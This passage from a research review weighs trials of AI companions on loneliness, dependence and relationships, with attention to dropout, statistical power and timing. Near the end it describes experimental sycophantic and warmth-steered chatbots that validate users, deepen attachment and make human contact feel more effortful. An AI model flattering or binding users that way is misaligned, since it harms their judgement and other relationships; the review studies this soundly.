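In *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships*, Ventura and Köbis (2024) recommend that researchers build their own AI for such trials. Companies don't let outsiders control their products closely enough to test one feature at a time. A companion and its user also adapt to each other, so it's hard to tell which one caused a change. Ventura and Köbis propose adjusting the AI on a random schedule. If Dan's companion becomes warmer in week three and another participant's in week six, and both people's behaviour changes after the update, the update probably caused the change.

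### Deactivation experiments

Trials that introduce an AI measure its effect on new users, so researchers who want to study existing users can take the AI away instead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. They also argue that this design is practical because people who have never used AI are becoming harder to find.

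The one-day group is a good comparison because both groups have agreed to abstain. If its members had carried on as usual, they would have known they were the control group, and more of them might have lost interest. But participants still know whether they have been asked to stop for a day or a fortnight, and many will guess what the researchers expect.

Taking an AI companion away doesn't always reverse the effects of using it. If a user's friends stopped inviting him out during a year of nights he spent with the app, a two-week experiment without the app would miss that harm, because the invitations won't come back in that time. The experiment could also exaggerate a harm or a benefit, because the first days without any familiar tool are unusual.

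Participants must also be willing to stop using AI. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would accept $40 a week to give it up, which probably excluded some of the most dependent. They screened 7,900 people and invited 1,250. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and the browser extension blocked all AI assistants, so the trial measured the effect of giving up AI in general. To isolate the effect of companionship, researchers would have to recruit companion users and block only the companion, leaving them an assistant for work.

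### Use, drop-out and non-compliance

A randomised trial can show cause and effect only for what was randomly assigned. In the ChatGPT trial, participants were randomly assigned to type or talk, but they chose how long to spend. Their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28, and those who used it more were lonelier at the end. This link is only a correlation, because something else could have affected both usage and loneliness. For example, someone whose relationship ended during the trial might have used ChatGPT more and been lonelier because of the breakup.

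Adjusting for minutes of use doesn't show what longer use does, and it can make the groups being compared less alike. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text. When the researchers held minutes constant, they were in effect comparing typical voice users with people who were unusually keen on text. The full groups were alike when the trial began, but these subsets may not have been. To learn what longer use does, researchers would have to assign it, for instance by limiting people to 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day.

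Guingrich and Graziano's analysis of anthropomorphism has the same limit. People who saw Replika as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships, but the study did not randomise how human-like it seemed to them.

Drop-out can make a trial show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a companion makes no difference to average loneliness, so that two groups of 100 people both average 18 at the end of a trial. If 20 people in the companion group, with an average of 23, leave before the last survey because the app is making them miserable, the remaining 80 will average 16.75. The companion will seem to have reduced loneliness by 1.25 points, or 0.25 SD on a scale with an SD of 5.

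People do drop out of studies for reasons connected with the AI. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week trial of exercise-coaching chatbots in which 18 people dropped out. Nine of them had the version without empathy, and only three had the most empathetic one. These numbers are tiny, but an analysis of only those who stayed might compare people who tolerate a chatbot without empathy with people who enjoy an empathetic one.

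In the deactivation experiment, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, possibly because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. Zhao and colleagues used statistical methods that assume people who left would have fared like those with similar recorded answers who stayed, which nobody can fully check. The two-week group ended up about 0.10 SD less lonely. For the difference in drop-out alone to produce that gap, the extra people who left the one-day group would have had to be about 0.7 SD less lonely than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, though a smaller difference in loneliness could account for part of the gap.

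Panel studies usually lose far more people. Of the 1,182 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, only 439 (37%) answered again a year later. The team applied a correction that estimates who was likely to return, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about the 743 people who didn't.

Participants may also stay in a trial without doing what it asked. Among those who finished the deactivation experiment, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied. Dropping the rest from the analysis could make the groups no longer comparable, because people who couldn't stay away from AI may be the most dependent on it, or may have had the worst fortnight.

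The safer approach is to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. This measures the effect of asking people to stop, which is usually smaller than the effect of stopping. If asking reduces loneliness by 0.08 SD and 80% of people comply, the effect on compliers is about 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1 SD, assuming that asking had no effect on the others. Researchers also have to detect lapses. Zhao and colleagues could see messages sent from a participant's ChatGPT account on any device, but they relied on participants to report using another AI on their phone.

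### How many people a study needs

Small trials can easily miss effects of the size that companions may have. For a trial with two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

n per group = 2 × 7.85 × (1 − r²) / d²

Here *d* is the effect in SDs that researchers want to detect, and *r* is the correlation between people's scores at the start and the end. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it's real.

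| Effect to detect | People per group, ignoring starting scores (*r* = 0) | People per group, adjusting for starting scores (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 174 | 89 |
| 0.2 SD | 393 | 200 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 801 |

Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect a third as large takes nine times as many people. Adjusting for starting scores reduces the number needed, because much of the variation in loneliness in June was already there in January. In the ChatGPT trial, each extra point of loneliness at the start went with 0.88 points more at the end. If the correlation was about that high, roughly 350 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. Researchers who need 800 people per group at the end and expect a fifth to drop out should recruit 1,000 per group.

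Zhao and colleagues planned their experiment to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD and found one of 0.10 SD. Surveying people several times gave them more precision than the formula suggests, but the result is still compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. An estimate had to reach roughly 0.09 SD to be statistically significant, so if the true effect was only 0.05 SD, the experiment could have detected it only by overestimating it.

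Detecting differences between subgroups requires far larger samples. If researchers want to know whether a companion affects lonely people differently from others, and half the participants are lonely, each subgroup has only half the sample and the researchers have to compare two uncertain estimates. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the subgroups therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, or about 3,200 per group even with *r* = 0.7. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take about 12,800 per group. A trial with a few hundred participants can suggest that some users respond differently, but it can rarely establish this, and researchers can conclude very little from failing to find a difference.

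The same arithmetic applies to null results. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health, but if their 183 participants were evenly split and *r* was 0.7, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 SD or more. Their result is some evidence against a large effect over three weeks, but it can't rule out a small one.

To claim that a companion makes no real difference, researchers have to decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose they choose 0.1 SD, which is half a point on the loneliness scale. If the estimate is 0.02 SD and the plausible range runs from −0.20 to 0.24, they have learned little, because the effect could still be large enough to matter in either direction. If the range runs from −0.03 to 0.07, they can say that any effect is too small to matter by their standard. People may reasonably disagree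 with that standard. Half a point would hardly matter to one user, but a company with a hundred million users might take it seriously.

### When to measure

Even a large randomised trial can mislead if researchers measure at the wrong times. *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (Pi and Hunter, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of companionship over time. Most were labelled "longitudinal", but none defined the term, and few tracked how users changed during the study rather than just comparing surveys from before and after it.

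Suppose Dan's loneliness score falls from 18 to 15 in his first two weeks with the app, because it's new and attentive, then returns to 18 by week twelve because he sees less of his friends. Comparing his scores from before he started and from week twelve would show no change. A researcher who stopped after two weeks would report a clear benefit, while one who surveyed him every two weeks could see that he was getting lonelier after the initial improvement.

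Pi and Hunter want preregistered plans, more varied participants and clearer criteria for calling a study longitudinal. They also say that one largely unexplored question is whether companions support or gradually replace human relationships. Trials of three to five weeks aren't well suited to answering it, because friends who call each other once a month could be drifting apart yet miss at most one call in that time.

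## Do people feel less lonely after being given a companion?

Experiments that assign people to use an AI have lasted from fifteen minutes to five weeks. People tend to feel somewhat less lonely right after talking to a caring chatbot. The longer trials have not found that chatbot users are less lonely weeks later than people who spent the time on something else.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

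For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues paid online workers in April 2023 to spend 15 minutes doing one of five things: talking to a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, talking to a chatbot posing as a human, talking to another worker, using YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. Before and afterwards, everyone answered three questions about how lonely they felt at that moment, scored out of 100.

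| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 | −0.25 |
| Talking to a chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 | −0.30 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 | −0.24 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 | −0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 | +0.15 |

The chatbot clearly did better than doing nothing, by 11.7 points, or roughly 0.4 SD. But doing nothing meant sitting alone without a phone, which made people lonelier, so this comparison overstates the chatbot's benefit over an ordinary evening.

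De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that the chatbot reduced loneliness as much as a human conversation and more than YouTube. The groups were too small to establish either. The test statistics imply that the chatbot's advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 8, so it could be due to chance. The chatbot could have been up to 7 points worse than the human or 6 points better. The human was also a stranger paid to chat, which is a weak standard for human company.

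The people who thought they were talking to a human had the largest drop in loneliness, but this doesn't show that the belief helped. The researchers analysed only the 37% who believed the deception, and someone who is enjoying a chat may find it easier to believe they are talking to a human.

Two larger experiments in May 2024 provide firmer evidence. In one, 1,381 people each spent 15 minutes with one of three GPT-4 chatbots. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant. It didn't change significantly with a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. The companion's advantage was 0.38 SD over the assistant and 0.50 SD over the limited chatbot.

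In the other experiment, 713 people answered the loneliness questions only after their chat, so earlier questions couldn't prompt them to look for a change. People with the companion scored 0.40 SD lower on loneliness than those with the limited chatbot. This gap probably didn't arise because 15 minutes with a grammar bot made people lonelier, since loneliness hardly changed among people who had one in the first experiment. De Freitas and colleagues add in the journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that distraction and talking about oneself don't explain the effect on their own.

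The short-term relief therefore looks real, though participants may exaggerate it. People who are asked about loneliness right after talking to a kind chatbot can probably guess what the researchers hope to hear.

### Does the relief build up?

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment. In the companion group, 314 people completed seven daily 15-minute chats with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In the control group, 362 people only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Averaged over the week, loneliness in the companion group fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, or by 0.20 SD. The after-chat scores were lower than the control group's every day, and significantly lower on four of the seven days.

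The scores before each chat are a better guide to whether the relief lasted until the next day. Companion users averaged 36.6 before chats over the week, while the control group averaged 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five. The companion users seem to have started each chat about as lonely as people who had no companion.

The control group's loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day, which over the week adds up to more than the relief from a single chat. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Without a control group, a week-long trial would have made the whole decline look like an effect of the chatbot.

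The team now describes the result more carefully. In the 2024 working paper, it wrote that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The journal version refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". In a passage that Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes, the team limits the claim to momentary feelings "at the time scales of a day and a week".

Guingrich and Graziano looked for a change in loneliness that would last beyond the conversation. Of their 183 participants, 155 completed the three weeks, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games. The surveys asked how often people had feelings such as having nobody to talk to, rather than how lonely they felt at that moment. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness on any of the four surveys. Nor did they differ in social health, measured with 18 questions about friendships, belonging and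 daily life. As the earlier calculation showed, a trial of this size could easily have missed a small effect.

The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. After one week, people with Replika averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", compared with 1.46 for people with word games. The gap was similar after two weeks and gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a stronger desire to connect with other people, which would be a good result if it led participants to contact friends. But the questions don't specify whose company people wanted. Replika may equally have increased a need for company that it couldn't satisfy, or the gap may be due to chance, since the study made many comparisons.

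Few participants kept talking to Replika after the trial. Four weeks later, 22% of those who had used it said they had carried on for at least a few days, compared with 62% of those who had played the *New York Times* games Mini Crossword, Wordle and Connections. Six of the 65 Replika users who answered were still chatting, while 26 of the 65 players were still playing. These games are unusually good at bringing people back each day, so the gap may owe as much to them as to Replika. Still, most people given a companion at random apparently feel no strong need to keep using it.

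Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether Replika had a greater effect on vulnerable people, judging vulnerability by participants' loneliness, social health, self-esteem, neuroticism and mental health conditions. The 31 more vulnerable users reported no greater effect on their social lives than the other 47, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a real difference.

In a similar five-week experiment, Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to have daily emotional conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi, while another 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them. These findings are about people's feelings towards the AI, so they don't show whether the conversations made anyone less lonely.

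### Feeling heard and seeing the AI as human-like

De Freitas's team and Guingrich and Graziano both used mediation analysis, which estimates how much one thing affects another through a third. De Freitas's team examined the role of feeling heard, the sense that someone has listened with understanding and respect. In the experiment with three chatbots, people rated how heard they felt at an average of 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In the mediation model, feeling heard accounts for about 6.1 points of the companion's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant.

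This explanation is plausible, and the experiment shows that people feel more heard by a chatbot with caring instructions, but not that feeling heard reduced their loneliness. Participants rated both after the same chat, and those who came away in a better mood may have judged the chatbot a better listener for that reason. The chatbots also differed in other ways. The companion had a name, Jessie, while the assistant labelled each message as the work of an AI system and asked people to wait while it was "processing" their request.

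Guingrich and Graziano's mediation analysis is about anthropomorphism. It has two steps:

1. Among people with Replika, each extra point of desire for company at the start went with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism.
2. Each extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 points more perceived impact on the person's social life, whether good or bad.

Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33), which is 57% of the total association between wanting company and perceived impact. People who saw Replika as more human-like mostly thought the impact was positive.

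This is weaker evidence than the comparison between Replika and the word games, because people were randomly assigned to use Replika but not to want company or to see the chatbot as human-like. Users who anthropomorphised it more may have differed from the rest in personality, circumstances or what they talked about. It is also unclear which came first. Someone who thinks Replika has helped them get on with their family may then come to see it as more human.

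Players who attributed more human-like qualities to the word games also reported a greater impact on their social lives, and this link was as strong for the games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30). A word game is unlikely to affect friendships by seeming to have a mind, so it's more likely that some people give high ratings to almost any question about the activity they've been doing. Wanting company was almost unrelated to seeing the games as human-like, so it does seem to be linked specifically to seeing a chatbot that way.

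The outcome was also people's opinion of how much Replika had helped or harmed their relationships. On the longer social health questionnaire, which didn't involve judging Replika, those who anthropomorphised it more scored no better or worse than the others. The analysis may therefore identify people who credit a companion with changing their social life, whether or not it did.

### A supportive chatbot or another student?

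In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot…?* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-semester student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a single sentence about their day. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini with instructions to be a friendly and supportive companion, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

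| Outcome | Another student | Sam | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness after two weeks, compared with the start | About 9% lower | About 2% lower | About 2% lower |
| Negative mood | Lower than with the journal | Lower than with the journal | Comparison group |
| Carrying on afterwards | Most common | Less than half as common as with another student | Least common |

Only the students who texted each other became significantly less lonely. Metko reports a similar pattern for positive mood and feelings of isolation. The chatbot did reduce negative mood, and UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* stresses that the researchers found no sign of the chatbot making anyone lonelier.

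Percentage changes are hard to compare with the effects in other trials. As a rough guide, suppose students started with an average of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, with an SD of 0.5. A fall of 9% would then be 0.18 points, or 0.36 SD, and a fall of 2% would be 0.08 SD. With about 100 students per group, and a correlation of 0.7 between starting and final scores, the trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.28 SD. That is enough to find an effect as large as the one for human texting in this example. It is also enough to show that any advantage Sam had over a one-sentence journal was probably modest, but not that Sam had no advantage.

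The human partners also had advantages unrelated to how they texted. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the pairs met briefly in person before they began, and that a partner on the same campus could invite a student to a study group or an event. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. To find out whether the replies themselves work better when a human writes them, researchers would have to pair strangers who never meet. But a university that wants to help its new students would care about the combined effect of the texting and these advantages, and the trial is quite persuasive about that effect.

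This finding may not apply to people with fewer opportunities to meet others. Most of the students weren't very lonely, which left little room for improvement, and they were surrounded by new classmates. Dunn suggests that companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some older adults. The researchers couldn't offer a nearby fellow student to someone like Irene, who is housebound and has outlived her friends.

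### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues had all 981 participants use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomised only the mode (text or one of two voices) and the type of conversation. In the March 2025 version of the abstract, they wrote that some kinds of chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". The October 2025 revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, supersedes that version. Its abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

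This null result concerns differences between modes and topics, not the effect of using ChatGPT at all. It is fairly informative about modes, because each had about 327 people and their loneliness at the start very closely predicted their loneliness at the end. The trial could therefore probably have detected a difference of about 0.1 SD. An engaging voice is unlikely to have made people much more or less lonely than text did at around five minutes a day, though the result could be different at an hour a day.

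The revised abstract also reports that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, regardless of mode or topic. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to spend. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations were small. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, but trust and social attraction weren't randomised either.

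De Freitas and colleagues found the opposite correlation. In their week-long experiment, people who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness after the chat. Both findings could be true if heavy use brings more comfort at the time and more trouble later. But people may also write more when a chat is going well and return more often when life is going badly, and in that case we couldn't infer the effect of extra use from either finding.

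Four of the ChatGPT trial's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, whose product they were testing, which is a good reason to want an independent replication. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes was unwelcome news for the company, but a conclusion that users' habits matter more than the chatbot's design suits its interests.

### Why short-term relief may not last

Suppose Dan rates his loneliness at 36 every evening, then at 30 after talking to his app, and is back at 36 by the next evening. De Freitas and colleagues would correctly record a six-point drop every day for a week, while Li and colleagues would correctly find no change after two weeks. Li accepts that people feel better straight after talking to an AI. She told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard".

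The two kinds of study also measure loneliness differently. Asking people whether they feel left out right now partly measures mood, which a pleasant conversation can change in minutes. How often they report having nobody to turn to depends more on the people in their life, and chatting with Sam doesn't add anyone to that group. Texting another student might, which would explain why only the human partners made a difference after two weeks, even though both kinds of partner improved mood.

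Novelty may also be part of the reason. In the week-long experiment, loneliness dropped most after the first chat, though the later drops were all about the same size. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis, in which 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with a chatbot called Mitsuku. Over time, they liked it less and told it less about themselves, and at the end they didn't see it as a friend. Mitsuku was much less capable than current chatbots, so people may lose interest more slowly now.

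A small lasting benefit is also possible. The trials that compared a companion with another activity for more than a week had fewer than about 100 people per group, too few to rule out such a benefit. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources from 2016 to January 2026 in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* and judged that evidence for sustained reductions in loneliness is only emerging.

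If a chat makes a bad evening easier, Dan has gained something even if he is just as lonely the next day. How much he has gained depends on whether the relief lasts ten minutes or until he falls asleep. The week-long experiment can't show which, because it measured loneliness immediately after the chat and then not again until the next day.

### What the loneliness scores leave unknown about relatedness

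None of these trials measured relatedness as SDT defines it, with questions about caring and being cared for. Guingrich and Graziano's social health questionnaire comes closest. It covers satisfaction with friends and family and support in a crisis, but not whether the person looks after anyone. It also covers whether people can handle things that go wrong, which is nearer to competence, so one overall score could hide a loss in relatedness if something else improved.

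In the ChatGPT trial, participants were less lonely on average by the end, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Whatever caused the two changes, researchers who measured only loneliness would have missed the drop in socialising.

The student trial has the best evidence on giving care. The researchers found that Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, but students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. If receiving support were enough, Sam's group should have done at least as well as the group with human partners. Li suggests that being able to support someone else makes people feel they matter, and that this may be missing with a companion.

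The trial doesn't directly test whether giving support makes people less lonely, because the researchers randomised the partner rather than the opportunity to give support. They had also designed Sam to listen and encourage, which gave students little reason to comfort it. A new trial could give everyone a chatbot and have half the chatbots ask for advice or talk about problems of their own. Researchers could also pair students with each other, let only one of each pair ask for help, and measure whether the other becomes less lonely.

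Researchers would also need to separate feeling heard from being known. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that a chatbot conversation lacks the "sense of being known by another person" and so creates no meaningful connection. Many participants in De Freitas's experiments felt heard by Jessie. After talking to either Jessie or an old friend, a person could give the same low score for feeling left out, although only the friend might notice if that person stopped calling.

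## Does a warmer or more flattering AI change what people want from it and from others?

A chatbot's makers decide how affectionate it is and how readily it agrees with its user. If Dan's app became more affectionate, he might feel drawn to it more often. If it always took his side, he might start to find talking to his sister more of an effort. Two large trials have tested these possibilities over several weeks by giving people different versions of the same AI. One trial varied its warmth and the other its sycophancy. Warmth and sycophancy often go together, though a warm AI can still disagree with its user. Three of the researchers behind the sycophancy trial had already reported that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic.

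### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure something gives, and wanting is the pull towards it. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains that people normally want things about as much as they enjoy them, but that the two depend on different brain processes and can diverge. In addiction, the best-known case, someone may crave a drug long after it stopped giving them pleasure, even while recognising the harm it does.

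Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the 1993 theory behind this distinction. It holds that certain dopamine systems in the brain produce wanting but not pleasure, and that drugs make these systems lastingly oversensitive in some vulnerable people, so they want the drugs more without liking them more.

If Dan uses his app more each month because he enjoys it more, his enjoyment explains the increase. But if he feels more drawn to it while enjoying it less, something else is bringing him back, and he may be losing control over his use. This gap between wanting and enjoyment is only a warning sign, because people also finish television series they enjoy less than they used to. Dependence requires both difficulty stopping and some harm or lost alternative. Researchers also disagree about how far the theory extends beyond drugs.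 *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* applies it to social networking sites, but acknowledges that it is still controversial to recognise addiction to them as a disorder.

### Five strengths of warmth

In a trial published in December 2025, Kirk and colleagues looked for a gap between liking and wanting. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered the final questions a month later.

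The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in many steps before producing each word. Kirk and colleagues trained one additional list, *v*, on thousands of pairs of warm and cool replies. Adding *v* partway through the process makes a warm reply more likely, and subtracting it makes a cool one more likely:

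adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × *v*

The multiplier λ sets how warm the model is. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At 1 it jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences of its own and shows an interest in the relationship. At −1 it is formal and impersonal. The researchers changed the model's internal numbers instead of giving it instructions such as "be warm" because participants can talk a model out of instructions more easily. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the settings produced evenly spaced differences in warmth and hardly affected how coherent the replies were.

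Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use an AI that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. This memory made little difference to most outcomes. Warmth may have partly substituted for it, because participants thought the warm versions were more personalised even when those versions had no access to earlier conversations.

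The table compares the two warm settings with the two cool ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cool, whole month | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 | The warm AI's advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (not significant) | Little change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week on average, faster with more warmth |
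| Sadness when the conversations end | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week on average, slightly faster with more warmth |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |

People tired of the warm AI and got used to the cool one at about the same rate, so each change accounts for roughly half of the narrowing of the gap between them. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the AI's displays of emotion may have put people off.

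### Did wanting grow?

Most of these measures concern feelings about the AI, and the main measure of wanting was a single statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Conversations resumed on Monday after each of the first three weeks but ended for good after the fourth, and sadness rose mainly in that final week. People might also have missed the routine and some paid work when the study ended, whatever they thought of the AI. Sadness rose among people with the cool AI too.

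Everyone had the same pay and routine, so these can't explain why people with the warm AI were sadder on average. Warmth very probably makes people more attached, but the evidence that it makes attachment *grow* faster is much weaker. Going from the coolest setting to the warmest added about 1.2 points a week to the rise, and this result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

Sadness at an ending is also a poor measure of wanting. The students who were upset when *Friends* ended didn't necessarily want another episode. Attendance couldn't show whether participants wanted the AI more over time, because they had to turn up every weekday. Two other measures come closer to capturing wanting. Warmth raised reliance, which included wishing to talk to the AI between sessions, by only 2.7 points. It raised people's stated likelihood of seeking companionship or support from AI in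 future by 5.8 points, after adjusting for their answers at the start. This second effect suggests that a month with a warm AI can increase demand for AI company in general, though nobody checked whether people went on to seek it.

The topic of conversation mattered more for reliance than the AI's warmth. People who discussed their feelings and personal lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last. Dan's reliance on the app may depend more on what he confides than on how warmly it answers.

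### The optional goodbye

At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. 44% chose to say goodbye, even though it took extra time and their pay was fixed. Kirk and colleagues included this choice to check the questionnaires against a measure that didn't depend on what people said about their feelings.

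The choice to say goodbye seems to partly reflect attachment. People who said goodbye averaged 66 on the sadness statement, compared with 36 for those who didn't. But 28% of the people who had talked to the AI only once also said goodbye, and they had little chance to become attached. Many people say please and thank you to chatbots, and some may have been curious how a machine would respond. Manners and curiosity could therefore account for more than half of the 44%.

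The month of conversations may have produced the other 16 percentage points, but people weren't randomly assigned to the studies. Someone willing to complete 21 sessions may be more conscientious, or fonder of chatbots, than someone who signs up for a single session.

Results from the random assignment within the longer study were more mixed. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm AI, but the warm and cool settings didn't differ significantly overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of those people felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. They may have been testing whether it would respond with any feeling, and found that it didn't.

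### Liking it less and wanting it more

Averages can't show whether the same people liked the AI less and wanted it more. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's trend in how engaging and likeable they found the AI from day to day, and the trend in their weekly sadness. The four profiles depend only on whether each trend went up or down.

| | Sadness at endings rose | Sadness at endings fell |
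|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | Engagement: about 45% | Satiation: about 13% |
| **Liking fell** | Dependency: about 23% | Disengagement: about 19% |

If nothing had changed and every trend were noise, each of the four boxes would hold about 25% of people, so the figure of nearly a quarter doesn't show that ordinary people were becoming dependent on a chatbot after a few hours of conversation. The boxes also ignore the size of a change, so someone whose liking slipped from 70 to 69 is counted as a decline along with someone who came to loathe the AI.

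Sadness rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 42%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of participants (0.68 × 0.42) would fall into the dependency category by chance, which makes 29% a better comparison. The actual share is smaller, so liking and wanting tended to move together, as they normally do.

The comparison between warm and cool AI is more informative, because noise should affect both groups. The dependency profile was more common with the warm AI, by one extra case for every 23 people exposed. Epidemiologists call this the number needed to harm and calculate it as follows:

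number needed to harm = 1 / (share with the warm AI − share with the cool AI)

One extra case per 23 people is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, such as 25% instead of 21%. If each group had about 800 people, the plausible range runs from almost no difference (one extra case per several hundred people) to about 8 points (one per 12). The paper's first version reported one per 20.

Even a precise figure wouldn't measure how many people were harmed, because nobody checked whether those in the dependency category had trouble stopping. A month of short, scheduled sessions also gave them little opportunity to lose control. The warm AI's ratings started higher, so they had more room to fall. The figure is best read as weak evidence that warmth slightly increases the number of people whose enjoyment fades while their attachment doesn't. That pattern isn't always unhealthy. Kirk and colleagues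 point out that the excitement of a marriage also fades, while a good marriage deepens and brings lasting benefits. They are concerned because people also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed.

### No discernible benefit to health

The warm AI lifted people's mood in the moment by about 3 points out of 100 more than the cool AI did, and this advantage shrank over the month. Warmth made no discernible difference to emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, or to social health, which combined loneliness and social ties. Neither measures relatedness, although social health comes closer.

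The estimated effects were −0.02 SD for emotional health and 0.05 SD for social health, and the plausible ranges stayed between −0.10 and 0.13 SD. Warmth at this dose is therefore unlikely to have had more than a small effect in either direction. But Maya, who talks to her companion for three hours a day, gets more than twenty times that dose.

After a month, talking about their emotional lives left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics did, by 0.09 SD. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this was a missed benefit rather than direct harm, because compared with people who had only one session, the political group was better off by 0.16 SD and the emotional group was about the same.

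This interpretation relies on a comparison between the two studies, which wasn't randomised. It would be surprising if debating policy with a chatbot improved people's mental health that much. Perhaps a daily paid routine helped them, or perhaps the people who signed up were already recovering. In either case, the emotional group should have had the same advantage, and something about their conversations cancelled it out, which would look more like harm. A third group, randomly assigned to a month without AI, could have settled the question.

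### What flattery does to other relationships

The sycophancy trial dealt more directly with other people. It is the fourth of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which Ibrahim and her co-authors published in May 2026. All the chats used GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. The last two studies also included a challenging version that looked for flaws in the user's reasoning.

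| Study | People | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated the support they would want from an AI or from someone close | They wanted more understanding (0.77 SD) and validation (0.64 SD) from people, but similar amounts of information from both |
| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal situation with one AI | The sycophantic AI gave more understanding (0.54 SD) and validation (0.73 SD) than the neutral one, but no more information |
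| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative | After the sycophantic AI, they expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 SD) and felt they had talked enough already (0.27 SD) |
| 4 | 1,364 | Had 12 chats over three weeks, or none | Less satisfaction with real interactions than with the neutral AI |
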